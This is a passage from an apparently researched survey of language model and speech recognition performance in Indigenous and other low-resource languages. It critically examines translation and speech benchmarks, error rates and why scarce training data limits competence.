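| Culture | 2.15 | 2.80 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 7.15 | 9.12 |

The models scored far lower in K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala with about a million speakers, than in the other languages. The three proprietary models averaged 0.67 for expression in K'iche', and the two open-weight models averaged 0.04. Among the Indigenous languages, the gap between the two groups was widest in Nahuatl, where the proprietary models averaged 5.28 and the open-weight models 1.33. This gap matters to anyone who wants a model that runs without a subscription or an internet connection.

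Some high scores in the culture row probably come from failed answers. K'iche' has the highest culture score of the five Indigenous languages but scores almost nothing on every other measure. The scale gives high marks to answers without cultural bias or offensive words, so an answer with almost no content can score well.

The study has other weaknesses. Its three lead authors work for LLYC, a communications consultancy, and Microsoft sponsored it while Microsoft's Phi-3 was one of the five models tested. There is no sign that this favoured Microsoft, since Phi-3 is in the weaker open-weight group. The prompts are a bigger problem. The team produced them with machine translators or whichever language model gave the best results, judging partly by translating the prompts back and partly by the quality of the answers. Bad translations lower scores, and choosing prompts by their answers raises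 them.

Both problems are worst for K'iche'. The report's inventory lists no automatic translator for K'iche', and the interpreters it thanks worked in Nahuatl, Aymara, Mapuche, Quechua and Guarani. The 0.42 may therefore reflect the quality of the prompts as much as the models' ability. It is believable that K'iche' fared worst, but the figure itself deserves little weight. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) counts fewer than 30 languages with a comprehensive benchmark that avoids machine translation.

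Lucas and colleagues also report a correlation of 91% between a language's presence on Wikipedia and how well the models performed in it. That calculation covers at most ten languages, including Spanish, Catalan and Basque, which each have hundreds of thousands of entries or more. A line between those three and a cluster of languages with almost no entries will fit well. The relationship is looser within the cluster, where Nahuatl, with 4,000 entries, scored higher overall than Guarani and Aymara, with about 5,000 each.

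The 35% of answers given in another language may include some where the model understood the question perfectly, such as a reply in Spanish to a question in Quechua. That reply is inconvenient for a bilingual speaker and useless to someone who speaks only Quechua. The IDB scores don't separate failures to understand a language from failures to produce it, but translation tests can.

### Translating out of a language and into it

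A model translating from Otomí into English has to understand Otomí, but it writes in English, which it does well. When it translates from English into Otomí, it has to write Otomí. Comparing its results in the two directions therefore gives a rough measure of the gap between how well the model understands Otomí and how well it writes it.

Alastruey and colleagues at Meta published the largest comparison of this kind in March 2026. They built two families of translation models. OMT-LLaMA, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, is Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 trained further on text in more than a thousand languages. OMT-NLLB, with 3 billion parameters, is the same size as NLLB-200, Meta's earlier translator for 200 languages, but accepts far more languages as input. The training material combined public collections, newly commissioned translations and text that other models had translated.

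For translation into English, the researchers asked how many languages each system understood well enough to be useful. Human raters had already scored a set of translations out of 5. An average above 2.5 roughly means that the translation conveys the core meaning of a sentence in most cases. The researchers treated 2.5 as passable and 3.5 as good. People could not rate 1,560 languages, so the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the human score from an automatic one and applied it to translations of Bible verses.

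By this estimate, NLLB-200 reached a passable level in 221 languages, OMT-LLaMA in 440 and OMT-NLLB in 416. All three reached a good level in about 130. The new systems roughly doubled the number of languages from which a reader can get the gist, but added hardly any with good translations. The estimate also has the weaknesses of Bible tests, and it applies a curve fitted to one kind of text to another kind. The numbers are best used to compare systems on the same test, and don't show how many languages the systems could translate well enough for use in a clinic.

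The comparison models, all open-weight, did much worse at translating from English into the same 1,560 languages. Their output fell to near-random after the best 300 to 400 languages, while OMT-LLaMA stayed above that level for about 1,200. This doesn't mean that the system writes more languages than it reads, because the 440 are languages with passable translations, while the 1,200 are languages where the output has some measurable relation to the right answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models, as Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't tune the prompts or add examples to make sure that each model knew which language the prompt meant. They also didn't test closed commercial models, such as GPT or Gemini.

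People scored a smaller sample of translations without using automatic measures. The sample covered 57 language pairs, counting each direction separately, with translations from OMT-LLaMA and from the comparison model with the best automatic scores. In the table, a "larger" language has at least a million sentence pairs translated by people rather than by other models.

| Direction | Pairs rated | Comparison model | OMT-LLaMA |
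|---|---|---|---|
| Larger to larger | 16 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| Smaller to larger | 15 | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| Larger to smaller | 18 | 1.61 | 2.99 |
| Smaller to smaller | 8 | 2.66 | 2.96 |

The comparison models scored more than a full point lower when the smaller language was the output, and 1.61 out of 5 is close to the bottom of the scale. For OMT-LLaMA the drop was about a quarter of a point. The groups contain different languages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models are weak at producing smaller languages largely because of what developers train them to do. Alastruey and colleagues describe the rise in the overall average, from 2.67 to 3.38, as a step from useless to useful for many language pairs, but only halfway to a really good score of 4.

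Both systems got the lowest possible score on most translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, and from Purépecha, a language of western Mexico, into Spanish. Translation from Spanish into one variety of Mixtec, also spoken in southern Mexico, was among those that improved the most.

Most speakers of Indigenous languages in Latin America need translation to and from Spanish rather than English. Alastruey and colleagues found that translating out of a small language was often harder when the output was a language other than English, while translating into a small language was about equally hard from English or another language. One exception was Aguaruna, also called Awajún, which OMT-LLaMA appeared to translate better into Spanish than into English. Possible reasons are that Aguaruna has more parallel text with Spanish and that the scoring is more lenient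 for Spanish output.

### Small specialised models and large general ones

The smallest of Meta's new models, OMT-LLaMA with 1 billion parameters, translated about as well as the general model Llama 3 with 70 billion. On BOUQuET, a collection of purpose-written sentences in 275 languages, their average chrF++ scores over both translation directions were 33.5 and 32.9. The 8-billion-parameter OMT-LLaMA scored 36.7. A model with a billion parameters can run on modest hardware, so the result matters where computing power is scarce.

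Results varied considerably around this average. The 1-billion model was two to four points behind the 70-billion one in well-resourced languages but made up the difference in languages with a moderate amount of data. Among languages with practically no data, the general model was slightly ahead of every OMT-LLaMA version. However, the chrF++ scores for translating into these languages were 11 to 14, about what unrelated text might score, so a difference of a point or two is meaningless. The comparison also covers only translation, and a specialised translation model cannot answer questions or help with forms, which many people want from a chatbot.

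For 20 of the hardest languages, the researchers went further and tried two remedies. Fine-tuning trained the model on translated sentence pairs in those languages. Retrieval left the model unchanged and put similar translated sentences into its input. Scores are in chrF++:

| | Into the language | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 9.4 | 20.7 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| with retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
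| with fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| with both | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's writing in these languages but not its understanding of them. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the many repeated English sentences in the training data, which came from sources such as the Bible, made the model's English output worse. Retrieval improved both writing and understanding, but its effect on understanding was more than twice as large. Understanding and producing a language therefore seem to benefit from different methods, at least for these languages, whose material ranged from 11,000 to 300,000 sentence pairs.

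### Why writing is harder than reading

Researchers have found the same asymmetry in many low-resource languages. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) reproduces it with four models for Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland with several written varieties, and lists three possible causes.

One reason models read low-resource languages better than they write them is that knowledge carries over from related languages more readily in reading. A model trained on Italian can guess the meaning of many Romansh words, but not how Romansh speakers would write them. A second reason is that a language may have several spellings or dialects. A model may be able to read them all, but it must choose one to write in, and that choice may differ from the reference text. In the Romansh study, newer versions of Gemini confused the varieties less but still strongly favoured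 those with more text. The third reason is tokenisation. A word split into six tokens takes six predictions to write, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

Omnilingual MT doesn't show which cause is responsible. Its training gave the model more text to learn to write from and a 256,000-token vocabulary that handles rarer scripts better, so the improvement could come from either. Variation within a language probably matters most for languages such as Otomí and Nahuatl, where scoring against a single reference lowers the marks of good sentences written in a different variety. Each of the three causes would affect some languages more than others, and a developer would need to know which one matters most before choosing a remedy.

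### A test whose direction is unclear

The meaning of a translation score depends on the direction of translation, which some studies don't state clearly. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 43 languages of Ghana, which are Indigenous in the broad sense that writers on Africa use. Forty-two of them had never appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark. The study used 200 Bible verses per language, gave the models no examples, and reported BLEU, a variant of chrF, and the average of the two.

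| Model | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K2 (best open-weight model) | 16.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B (lowest average) | 4.2 | 19.9 |

*Nsanku* does not state outright whether the models translated into English or out of it. File names such as "twi-eng", for Twi and English, suggest translation into English, but a few passages suggest the opposite by calling the Ghanaian Bible text the reference. The scores point towards English. In Meta's tests, models that could barely read a language still scored about 20 on chrF++ when they wrote English, and about 10 when they had to write the language. The weakest models in *Nsanku* scored 19 to 20. The two sets of tests used different texts, so this is only a hint, but the *Nsanku* results most likely measure understanding.

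The scores may be less encouraging than they look, because English Bible verses are among the most widely copied texts on the web. A model that recognises a name and one or two other words could recite the verse from memory and get a high BLEU score for matching the exact wording. Moore and colleagues warn that the verses may have been in the training data. The ranking of languages raises further doubt. Siwu, which has few speakers, came first with an average of 25.7, ahead of Twi, the most widely studied language of Ghana, with 21.8. Ewe, another major language, got 16.5, and Nkonya came last with 11.7. The researchers think that the quality and completeness of each Bible translation affected the results.

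They also rated how consistent each model was across languages and found that none combined high scores with high consistency. Consistency here is the inverse of how much a model's scores vary, so a model that does badly everywhere counts as consistent. Even so, the models with the best average scores were also among the most uneven, and a model's average is a poor guide to how it will do in any one of the 43 languages.

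### Writing captions in five languages

A newer test focuses on producing language and includes several of the languages in the study by Vasselli and colleagues. In 2026, AmericasNLP, a yearly workshop on language technology for the Indigenous languages of the Americas, ran a competition to caption pictures of Indigenous life. Bui, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning*, report that eight teams entered 27 systems in Bribri, Guarani, Yucatec Maya, Nahuatl and Wixárika. The organisers ranked the systems by chrF++, and then people judged the best ones. Bui and colleagues conclude that the task remains largely unsolved. The strongest systems wrote captions that readers could understand but that lacked detail and missed what was culturally specific in the pictures.

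Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, found that current models that take images as input could not caption in these languages at all. Their system, the overall winner, first had a model describe the picture in Spanish. It then searched a bank of Spanish sentences with known translations for those most like the description. It passed up to 80 of them, with some sample captions, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the final caption.

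| Language | Translated pairs in the bank | chrF++ in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Nahuatl (Orizaba) | 16,145 | 25.4 |
| Guarani | 53,183 | 23.1 |
| Yucatec Maya | none | 21.1 |
| Bribri | 7,508 | 17.9 |
| Wixárika | 8,966 | 17.6 |

The scores are low, although in Bribri and Nahuatl they are more than two and a half times those of the organisers' baseline. The Guarani results show that development scores can overstate progress. The system scored 48.2 during development but 23.1 in the competition. The development set had only 50 captions, and the prompt for each contained the other 49, so the model could copy their style and vocabulary. Dhawan and colleagues had cautioned that this could inflate the result. Artificial Guarani examples also contributed much of the development score, which fell to between 20 and 23 without them.

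Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and stronger ones exist, but the competition shows the limits of what a large model could do in early 2026. Given dozens of examples, it could sometimes write an intelligible Bribri or Wixárika sentence about a picture that another model had already described in Spanish.

### Fluent text and grammatical judgement

A model that writes a language well may still judge its grammar poorly. For *M-GATE*, professional linguists wrote sentences that test rules absent from English, such as Finnish vowel harmony, and models judged whether each was grammatical. The score is a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The best of 53 models scored 0.36, and many that translate competently scored close to 0.

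The test's results look worse than everyday performance because the linguists deliberately kept the sentences that current models found hardest, and because the benchmark includes only languages with a widely accepted written standard. Cusco-Collao Quechua and Guarani barely qualified, since speakers could dispute some of the judgements, and most Indigenous languages would not qualify.

The models mostly accepted incorrect sentences and seldom rejected correct ones. If a teacher asks a chatbot to proofread a Quechua worksheet, it is therefore more likely to miss a mistake than to flag a correct sentence.

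## Speech recognition: languages listed as supported and languages transcribed usably

A program that proofreads Quechua only helps people who write it. Some speakers of Indigenous languages cannot read, and others learned to read only in Spanish, English or another school language. Many of these languages exist mainly in speech, with few books and several competing spellings. A speech recogniser could let their speakers dictate messages, search by voice or subtitle local broadcasts. It could also make sound archives searchable. Keren and colleagues point out that unsearchable recordings of folktales and political speeches are of little use to researchers, teachers or the community. They add that the lack of such tools may push younger speakers towards languages in which voice technology works.

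### What "supported" is worth

Whisper, one of the most widely used speech recognisers, lists 99 languages as supported. Keren and colleagues compared its latest large version, large-v3, with their own system, Omnilingual ASR, using only languages that Whisper lists. The table shows the average character error rate (CER) on each of four collections of recordings.

| Recordings | Languages | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual ASR (largest) |
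|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (MLS) | 8 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia sentences read aloud (FLEURS) | 81 | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Religious readings (MMS-Lab) | 66 | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 76 | 55.6% | 6.4% |

Whisper did slightly better on audiobooks, which are in eight European languages with a lot of transcribed speech. In the other collections, it got between a fifth and more than half of the characters wrong on average, although every language was listed as supported.

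The averages depend heavily on the worst cases, because a few languages in which a recogniser outputs far too much text can raise the mean. On a second portion of the same Common Voice data, Whisper averaged 27.3%, half its average on the first. One remedy is to report the worst cases separately. For example, the competition described in ML-SUPERB's *challenge overview* publishes the average CER of the 15 worst of its 154 languages.

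The results are worse for unscripted speech. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde et al., 2026) tested recognisers on WAXAL, a collection of recordings in which people describe pictures in 19 African languages. Four of the 19 are listed as supported by Whisper large-v3, and its word error rate (WER) was 78% in Lingala, 101% in Malagasy, 111% in Shona and 117% in Amharic. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, which is lower than Whisper's rate in the last three languages.

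Newer commercial systems have the same problem. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) compared several recognisers on Indian languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash supports Manipuri, the main language of the north-eastern state of Manipur, but had a WER of 103% in it, while three specialised Indian systems scored between 38% and 42%. The Manipuri test had only 20 minutes of audio, and people write Manipuri in two scripts, so part of Gemini's error may come from using the wrong one. Gemini's WER was much lower, at 39%, in Mizo, which Google does not list as supported.

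Recent speech recognisers differ widely in accuracy on Māori. *BuzzASR* (2026) gives error rates on sentences read aloud of 7.8% for Omnilingual ASR, 17.2% for Whisper, 42.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 74.6% for a system from the Canadian company Cohere. The paper calls these word error rates (WER), but they may be character error rates (CER), which would not change the ranking of the systems. For Luganda, a major language of Uganda, the paper puts Omnilingual ASR at 6.9%, while Olufemi and colleagues measured a WER of 41.6% on FLEURS. The two tests used partly different recordings, but a gap of that size is typical of the difference between CER and WER.

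### How Omnilingual ASR works

Meta's earlier system, Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), covered about 1,100 languages. Meta pretrained it on about 500,000 hours of untranscribed audio, then trained it on 45,000 hours of transcribed audio. Much of the audio was readings of religious texts, because few other texts have been recorded in over a thousand languages.

Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. It is only slightly more accurate than MMS on collections that both systems were built for, with a character error rate of 1.9% against 2.1% on religious readings in 1,143 languages, and 6.2% against 6.3% on FLEURS. Its main advance is therefore the languages and kinds of speech it adds.

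Meta paid for new recordings in 348 languages, about 3,350 hours in all. It aimed to record ten native speakers of each language for an hour each. Speakers could choose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Some were not comfortable writing their language, so typists transcribed for them, or one person wrote the words down by hand and another typed them up elsewhere. About half of the serious transcript faults that checkers found were mismatches between the recording and the text.

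Training began with 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts. Of these, 3.84 million hours were in 1,239 identified languages, and nobody had identified the language of the rest. The part of the system that processes sound, called the *encoder*, learns by predicting hidden slices of sound, each 25 milliseconds long. The training program compares each prediction, *c*, with the true slice, *q*, and with 100 wrong slices from elsewhere in the recording. The penalty is:

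−log( e^sim(*c*, *q*) / Σ e^sim(*c*, *q̃*) )

"sim" measures how similar two slices are, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates *q̃*. If the prediction is equally similar to every candidate, the fraction is 1/101 and the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty falls as the prediction becomes more similar to the true slice and less similar to the others. The largest encoder has about 7 billion parameters.

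Next, the developers added a *decoder*, which turns the encoder's output into text, and trained both parts on transcribed speech. They built two versions. The simpler one predicts a character for each slice of sound. The other is a small language model with 1.2 billion parameters that generates the transcript one character at a time, based on the text so far. The second version is more accurate, partly because users can specify the language and script. The simpler one often produced text in the wrong script, especially for languages with little data. In one experiment, specifying the language and script cut the second version's CER on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%.

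Languages with few recordings would have almost no effect on training if the program drew examples at random. The developers therefore drew small languages more often than their share of the data. Within each collection, the chance of drawing a given language is proportional to:

(*n* / *N*)^β

where *n* is the hours available in that language and *N* is the total for the collection. Suppose one language has 100 times as many hours as another. With β = 1, the program draws it 100 times as often. With β = 0.25, the value the developers chose for transcribed speech, it draws it about three times as often, and with β = 0 equally often. In trial runs with a smaller model, complete equality across languages and collections lowered the mean CER for languages with under 10 hours of transcribed speech from 26.4% to 21.1%. A milder adjustment was less accurate for these languages, at 23.1%, but made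 fewer errors on noisier recordings, so the developers chose it.

### Results by amount of transcribed speech

The largest model's results depend strongly on how many hours of transcribed speech each language had in training.

| Transcribed speech | Languages | Mean CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
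| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

The last row includes most of the languages that are new to speech recognition, and nearly two-thirds of them have a CER above 10%. Results vary widely even among languages with similar amounts of data. Puno Quechua, from southern Peru, had a CER of 1.3% with 9.9 hours of data, while Eloyi, a language of Nigeria, had a CER of 38.9% with 7.6 hours. Puno Quechua probably benefits from the more than thirty other varieties of Quechua in the training data.

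Keren and colleagues built a version of the model for languages with no transcribed speech in the training data. It was trained to transcribe a recording after receiving several others in the same language with their transcripts. Someone whose language is missing from that data can then supply a few transcribed recordings, without further training of the model.

To test this, the researchers left 32 languages out of the transcribed data. The best ordinary model had a mean CER of 26.3% in these languages, while the new version reached 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten. In a separate test, picking examples close in meaning to the target recording cut errors by up to 11% compared with a random choice. Half of the 32 languages were well-resourced, chosen to represent languages that appear in several collections. The encoder's pretraining probably included untranscribed audio in many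 of them. Error rates could be higher for a language with almost no recordings anywhere.

Olufemi and colleagues tried the method on spontaneous speech in seven African languages. With ten examples, the largest model still had a mean WER of about 50%. A model less than a quarter of its size averaged 31% after fine-tuning on 25 hours or more of the language, but that much transcribed speech costs far more to collect than ten examples.

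### The 78% headline

Keren and colleagues report that 78% of languages, or 1,237 of 1,570, reach a CER of 10% or less. The count leaves out languages that did not fit into any of 14 language groups. In the trial runs, these leftover languages had about twice the average error. The results by hours of speech cover 1,676 languages and give a similar share, 76%, so the omission matters little. A more serious question is what kind of speech the tests contain. The results for the Americas look suspiciously good:

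| Group | Languages | Mean CER | CER of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 83 | 2.0% | 82 |
| Andes | 67 | 2.0% | 66 |
| North America | 42 | 4.8% | 37 |
| Mexico and Central America | 159 | 7.8% | 115 |

On reported scores, the system makes fewer errors in Amazonian languages than in English, French and six other European languages read for audiobooks, where its CER is 2.4%, but the test material probably explains this. Keren and colleagues say that the results by language group depend largely on MMS-Lab, the collection of religious readings, because it covers so many languages. Its recordings are clean and include only a handful of speakers per language. The system's average CER on that collection is 1.9%, almost exactly its score in the Amazon and the Andes. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) notes that few researchers have independently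 tested modern recognisers on Amazonian languages.

The same models did much worse on the new recordings that Meta had paid for, in which people talk about everyday subjects, than on the religious readings. In languages it was trained on, the version that takes ten examples had a character error rate of 4.3% on the readings and 23.2% on the new recordings. A stronger variant scored 2.5% and 13.4%, so the error rate was more than five times higher on the new recordings for both.

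Part of this gap arises because the new recordings are mostly in languages with little other data. Two further experiments reduce that problem. The first used thirteen languages in the new recordings that already had speech in other collections. A model trained only on those other collections had a CER of 39.5% on the new recordings, and adding the new speech to its training data cut this to 11.5%. In the second experiment, a model trained only on religious readings had a CER of 35.7% on FLEURS, while a model trained on all the data had a CER of 12.0%, even though the religious readings covered all the same languages. A low error rate on scripture is therefore weak evidence that a system can transcribe other kinds of speech.

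### Reading aloud and talking

In *read speech*, a person reads a prepared sentence. In *spontaneous speech*, people decide what to say as they go. They hesitate, restart sentences, run words together and borrow words from other languages, often with noise in the background. Most multilingual test collections contain read speech because it is cheap to make, since the text already exists and nobody has to transcribe the recording. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the approved clips in the Pashto part of Common Voice last about four seconds on average, and that a small group of volunteers recorded most of them.

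Faults in these collections can also distort the results. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, a study for Google, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked Common Voice, FLEURS and a third widely used collection. They found significant problems in some languages and warned of "an illusion of success". One broad class of problem was more common in languages with little institutional backing.

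Olufemi and colleagues make it possible to compare the same model's performance on both kinds of speech. The table shows the WER of the largest Omnilingual ASR model in the six languages that both collections include.

| Language | Read aloud (FLEURS) | Describing a picture (WAXAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 12.1% | 35.3% |
| Shona | 15.2% | 25.4% |
| Amharic | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| Luganda | 41.6% | 31.9% |
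| Fula | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Oromo | 59.8% | 44.6% |

Error rates were higher for spontaneous speech than for read speech in four languages, and in Lingala the rate nearly tripled. In Luganda and Oromo, error rates were lower for spontaneous speech. The Oromo reading test had only 41 sentences, and differences in dialect or spelling between the collections may also have affected the results. So read speech is usually easier, but a developer cannot estimate the error rate for conversation by adding a fixed amount to a FLEURS score.

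Banga, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Monsoon*, argue that the shortage of accurately transcribed spontaneous speech now holds back most languages more than model design does. They trained Whisper on conversations between pairs of people and compared it with a similar model trained on public collections. The two did about equally well on the second model's own tests. On conversations, the first model's word error rate was 20 to 44 percentage points lower, by a measure based on meaning. The researchers developed the method for collecting these conversations, so they have an interest in the result, but it agrees with the Meta experiments.

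### Spontaneous speech in tribal and Indigenous languages

Pulikodan and colleagues built SraVaani, a speech recogniser that covers 65 Indian languages and dialects. Most Indian recognisers cover no more than the 22 languages on India's official list. The team trained SraVaani on about 31,000 hours of transcribed speech, but 76% of it was in 13 languages, and 24 languages had less than an hour each. They also trained it to match recordings with the pictures that speakers were describing, which requires no transcripts.

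They then tested it on people describing pictures in 32 languages that no competing model was listed as supporting. The median WER was 50.65%. The table shows results for eight of these languages, with Gemini 3 Flash for comparison.

| Language | SraVaani WER | Gemini 3 Flash WER | Minutes of test audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garo | 9.5% | 69.4% | 64 |
| Mizo | 25.3% | 39.2% | 21 |
| Bhojpuri | 34.8% | 45.0% | 125 |
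| Chakma | 51.2% | 104.4% | 65 |
| Karbi | 63.3% | 76.3% | 12 |
| Kokborok | 68.2% | 87.8% | 38 |
| Sumi | 78.5% | 95.1% | 24 |
| Nyishi | 93.9% | 90.7% | 8 |

The overall median makes the results for tribal languages look better than they are, because the 32 languages include close relatives of Hindi such as Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers. For the twelve languages of tribal peoples in India's north-east, the median is about 66%.

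Pulikodan and colleagues credit Garo's low WER of 9.5% to related languages with more data. Bodo, a relative of Garo, has over 100 hours of transcribed speech, but Kokborok is also related to Bodo and its WER is 68.2%. A more obvious difference is the amount of transcribed speech in each language, which is between 10 and 100 hours for Garo and fewer than 10 for Kokborok. However, Chakma has as much as Garo, and SraVaani still got half of its words wrong, so hours alone do not explain the result either. The tests are also small, with under 30 minutes of audio in 23 of the 32 languages. The test speech comes from the same collection as much of the training speech, and Pulikodan and colleagues warn that the system may do worse on recordings made elsewhere.

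The African results are similar. Omnilingual ASR's list of 1,600 languages includes all 19 that Olufemi and colleagues tested, but its largest model had an average WER of 52.3% on them. The rate ranged from 21.8% in Malagasy to 85.2% in Wolaytta, a language of southern Ethiopia, so a language's place on the list is a poor guide to how well the model transcribes it.

Comparable tests in the Americas are only beginning. A 2025 competition run by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Common Voice, covered spontaneous speech in 26 low-resource languages, including Toba Qom (northern Argentina), Papantla Totonac (eastern Mexico) and Puno Quechua. Mozilla released 11 hours of Toba Qom data from 25 speakers. Entrants had no spontaneous speech to train on for Puno Quechua and four other languages.

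The older MMS proved a better starting point than Whisper. *Shared Task* (Ivanov) describes the fine-tuned MMS models that won three of the four categories. In *Task Arithmetic with Support Languages for Low-Resource ASR*, Rafkin, DeGenaro and Yang (2026) report that the organisers' fine-tuned MMS model beat most of the Whisper systems they entered. They also found that the smallest Whisper model beat the largest in many languages, possibly because they compressed the large model and adjusted only a small part of it.

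Checking transcripts takes longer than recording speech. About 474,000 people speak Puno Quechua. By March 2026, volunteers had recorded 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech in the language, but only 5.18 hours had passed validation, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026).

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Researchers do not agree on which error rates are usable. Pulikodan and colleagues call a WER of 30 to 40% usable, while Keren and colleagues use a CER of 10% as a rough mark of quality across languages. A CER of 10% can mean that half the words are wrong. In tests by Olufemi and colleagues, the best fine-tuned models had a CER that was about 17% of their WER in Shona and 25% in Luganda. At those ratios, a CER of 10% corresponds to a WER of roughly 60% in Shona and 40% in Luganda.

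The accuracy needed also depends on the task. An archive search can find a recording if the system recognises the search word just once in it. If the WER is 50% and errors fall at random, a word spoken three times has an 87.5% chance of being transcribed correctly at least once (1 − 0.5³). Real errors don't fall at random, and a system may misspell a rare place name every time. Even so, a recogniser that is useless for dictation could help an archivist find the right tape. Tyers and Meyer (2021), in *What shall we do with an hour of data?*, tested early models for 31 under-served languages on tasks such as spotting keywords and drafting transcripts for people to correct.

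Dictation needs much lower error, because the user has to find and fix each mistake. At a WER of 30%, the user would have to correct about three words in every ten, and many people would find typing faster. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), a pilot study of interviews in English, Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori, comes closest to testing a threshold. With a WER of 12.1%, Whisper met historians' needs for a first draft of a transcript. But some versions were poor at detecting and transcribing passages in other languages, so the 12.1% average would not be much help to an interviewer who wanted the Māori parts.

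Of the three, subtitles have the least room for error, because viewers have no time to correct them and deaf viewers cannot compare them with the sound. The type of error matters as well as the number. One of the models that Olufemi and colleagues tested split the Acholi word *kacato* into *ka cato*, which a reader can easily repair. Another began a sentence in Soga, a language of Uganda, correctly and then wrote *emiti* more than 100 times. Native speakers found this kind of repetition in 14 of the 19 languages, although it affected only about 1% of recordings.

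Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, but give no error rate for that work. Olufemi and colleagues, who did not test Hausa, consider the error rates they found too high for healthcare without further checks.

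## Why being in the training data does not give competence

GPT-4.1's results in Wayuunaiki and Omnilingual ASR's in Wolaytta show that having some training data in a language is not enough to make a model competent in it. The data may be too scarce, wrong or one-sided. The tokeniser may break the language's words into unhelpful pieces, and the model may never have learned to answer in the language. More text would fix only some of these problems.

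### Too little text

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, and includes each language in proportion to its share of Common Crawl. The table takes the share for English from *M-GATE* and the shares for the other languages from Lucas and colleagues.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Tokens in the training set | One token in every |
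|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | about 6 trillion | 2.4 |
| Basque | 0.04% | 6 billion | 2,500 |
| Quechua | 0.0006% | 90 million | 167,000 |
| Aymara | 0.0001% | 15 million | 1 million |

These numbers are rough because the shares count web pages rather than tokens and vary between releases of the archive. *M-GATE* puts Quechua at 0.001%, which would give 150 million tokens. At three tokens per word, 90 million tokens are 30 million words and 15 million tokens are 5 million words, the upper limit of Zamir and colleagues' lowest tier, which they consider too small for direct training.

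A model learns a word by training on many different sentences that contain it. A word that appears once in every million words would occur about 5 million times in the English text, 30 times in the Quechua and 5 times in the Aymara. Five sentences may be enough for a model to learn that a word exists, but they are rarely enough for it to learn all the word's meanings or how to use it.

An experiment in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) shows how little a model gains from a tiny amount of text. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data that excluded all ordinary text in Achenese, from northern Sumatra, and in Wolof and Yoruba, from West Africa, but included translation test questions in these languages with their answers. Even with 100 copies of each question, the larger model's BLEU score for translating into English was 0.7 for Achenese, 1.3 for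 Yoruba and 1.8 for Wolof, all close to zero. The Yoruba score was slightly lower than without the copies. The researchers conclude that a model can benefit from leaked answers only if it already has some grounding in the language. The results also suggest that repeating a small text many times does not make up for a lack of text.

More good text would help, but much of what is needed does not exist online. Pava and colleagues point out that over 6,000 languages lack support in mainstream devices, operating systems and applications, so their speakers cannot produce enough data. Of the seven Indigenous languages that Lucas and colleagues studied, Windows was available only in Quechua and Guarani, and none of the four social networks they checked was available in any of the seven. Existing text is also hard to find. When the team searched Google in Quechua, only one result in 14 was mostly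 in Quechua, and most of the others were in Spanish.

### Mislabelled, machine-translated and one-sided text

Developers sort web pages by language with an identification program, and even a very accurate program does badly on rare languages. Suppose 6 pages in every million are in Quechua, as in the table above. A program that finds all 6 but wrongly labels 10 other pages as Quechua is right about 99.999% of the time, yet 10 of the 16 pages it labels as Quechua are in other languages. Common Crawl's language shares come from a program of this kind, so the real amount of Quechua could be smaller than the table suggests, or larger if the program misses pages.

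In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked 205 single-language collections from five large public datasets by hand. At least 15 had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were of acceptable quality.

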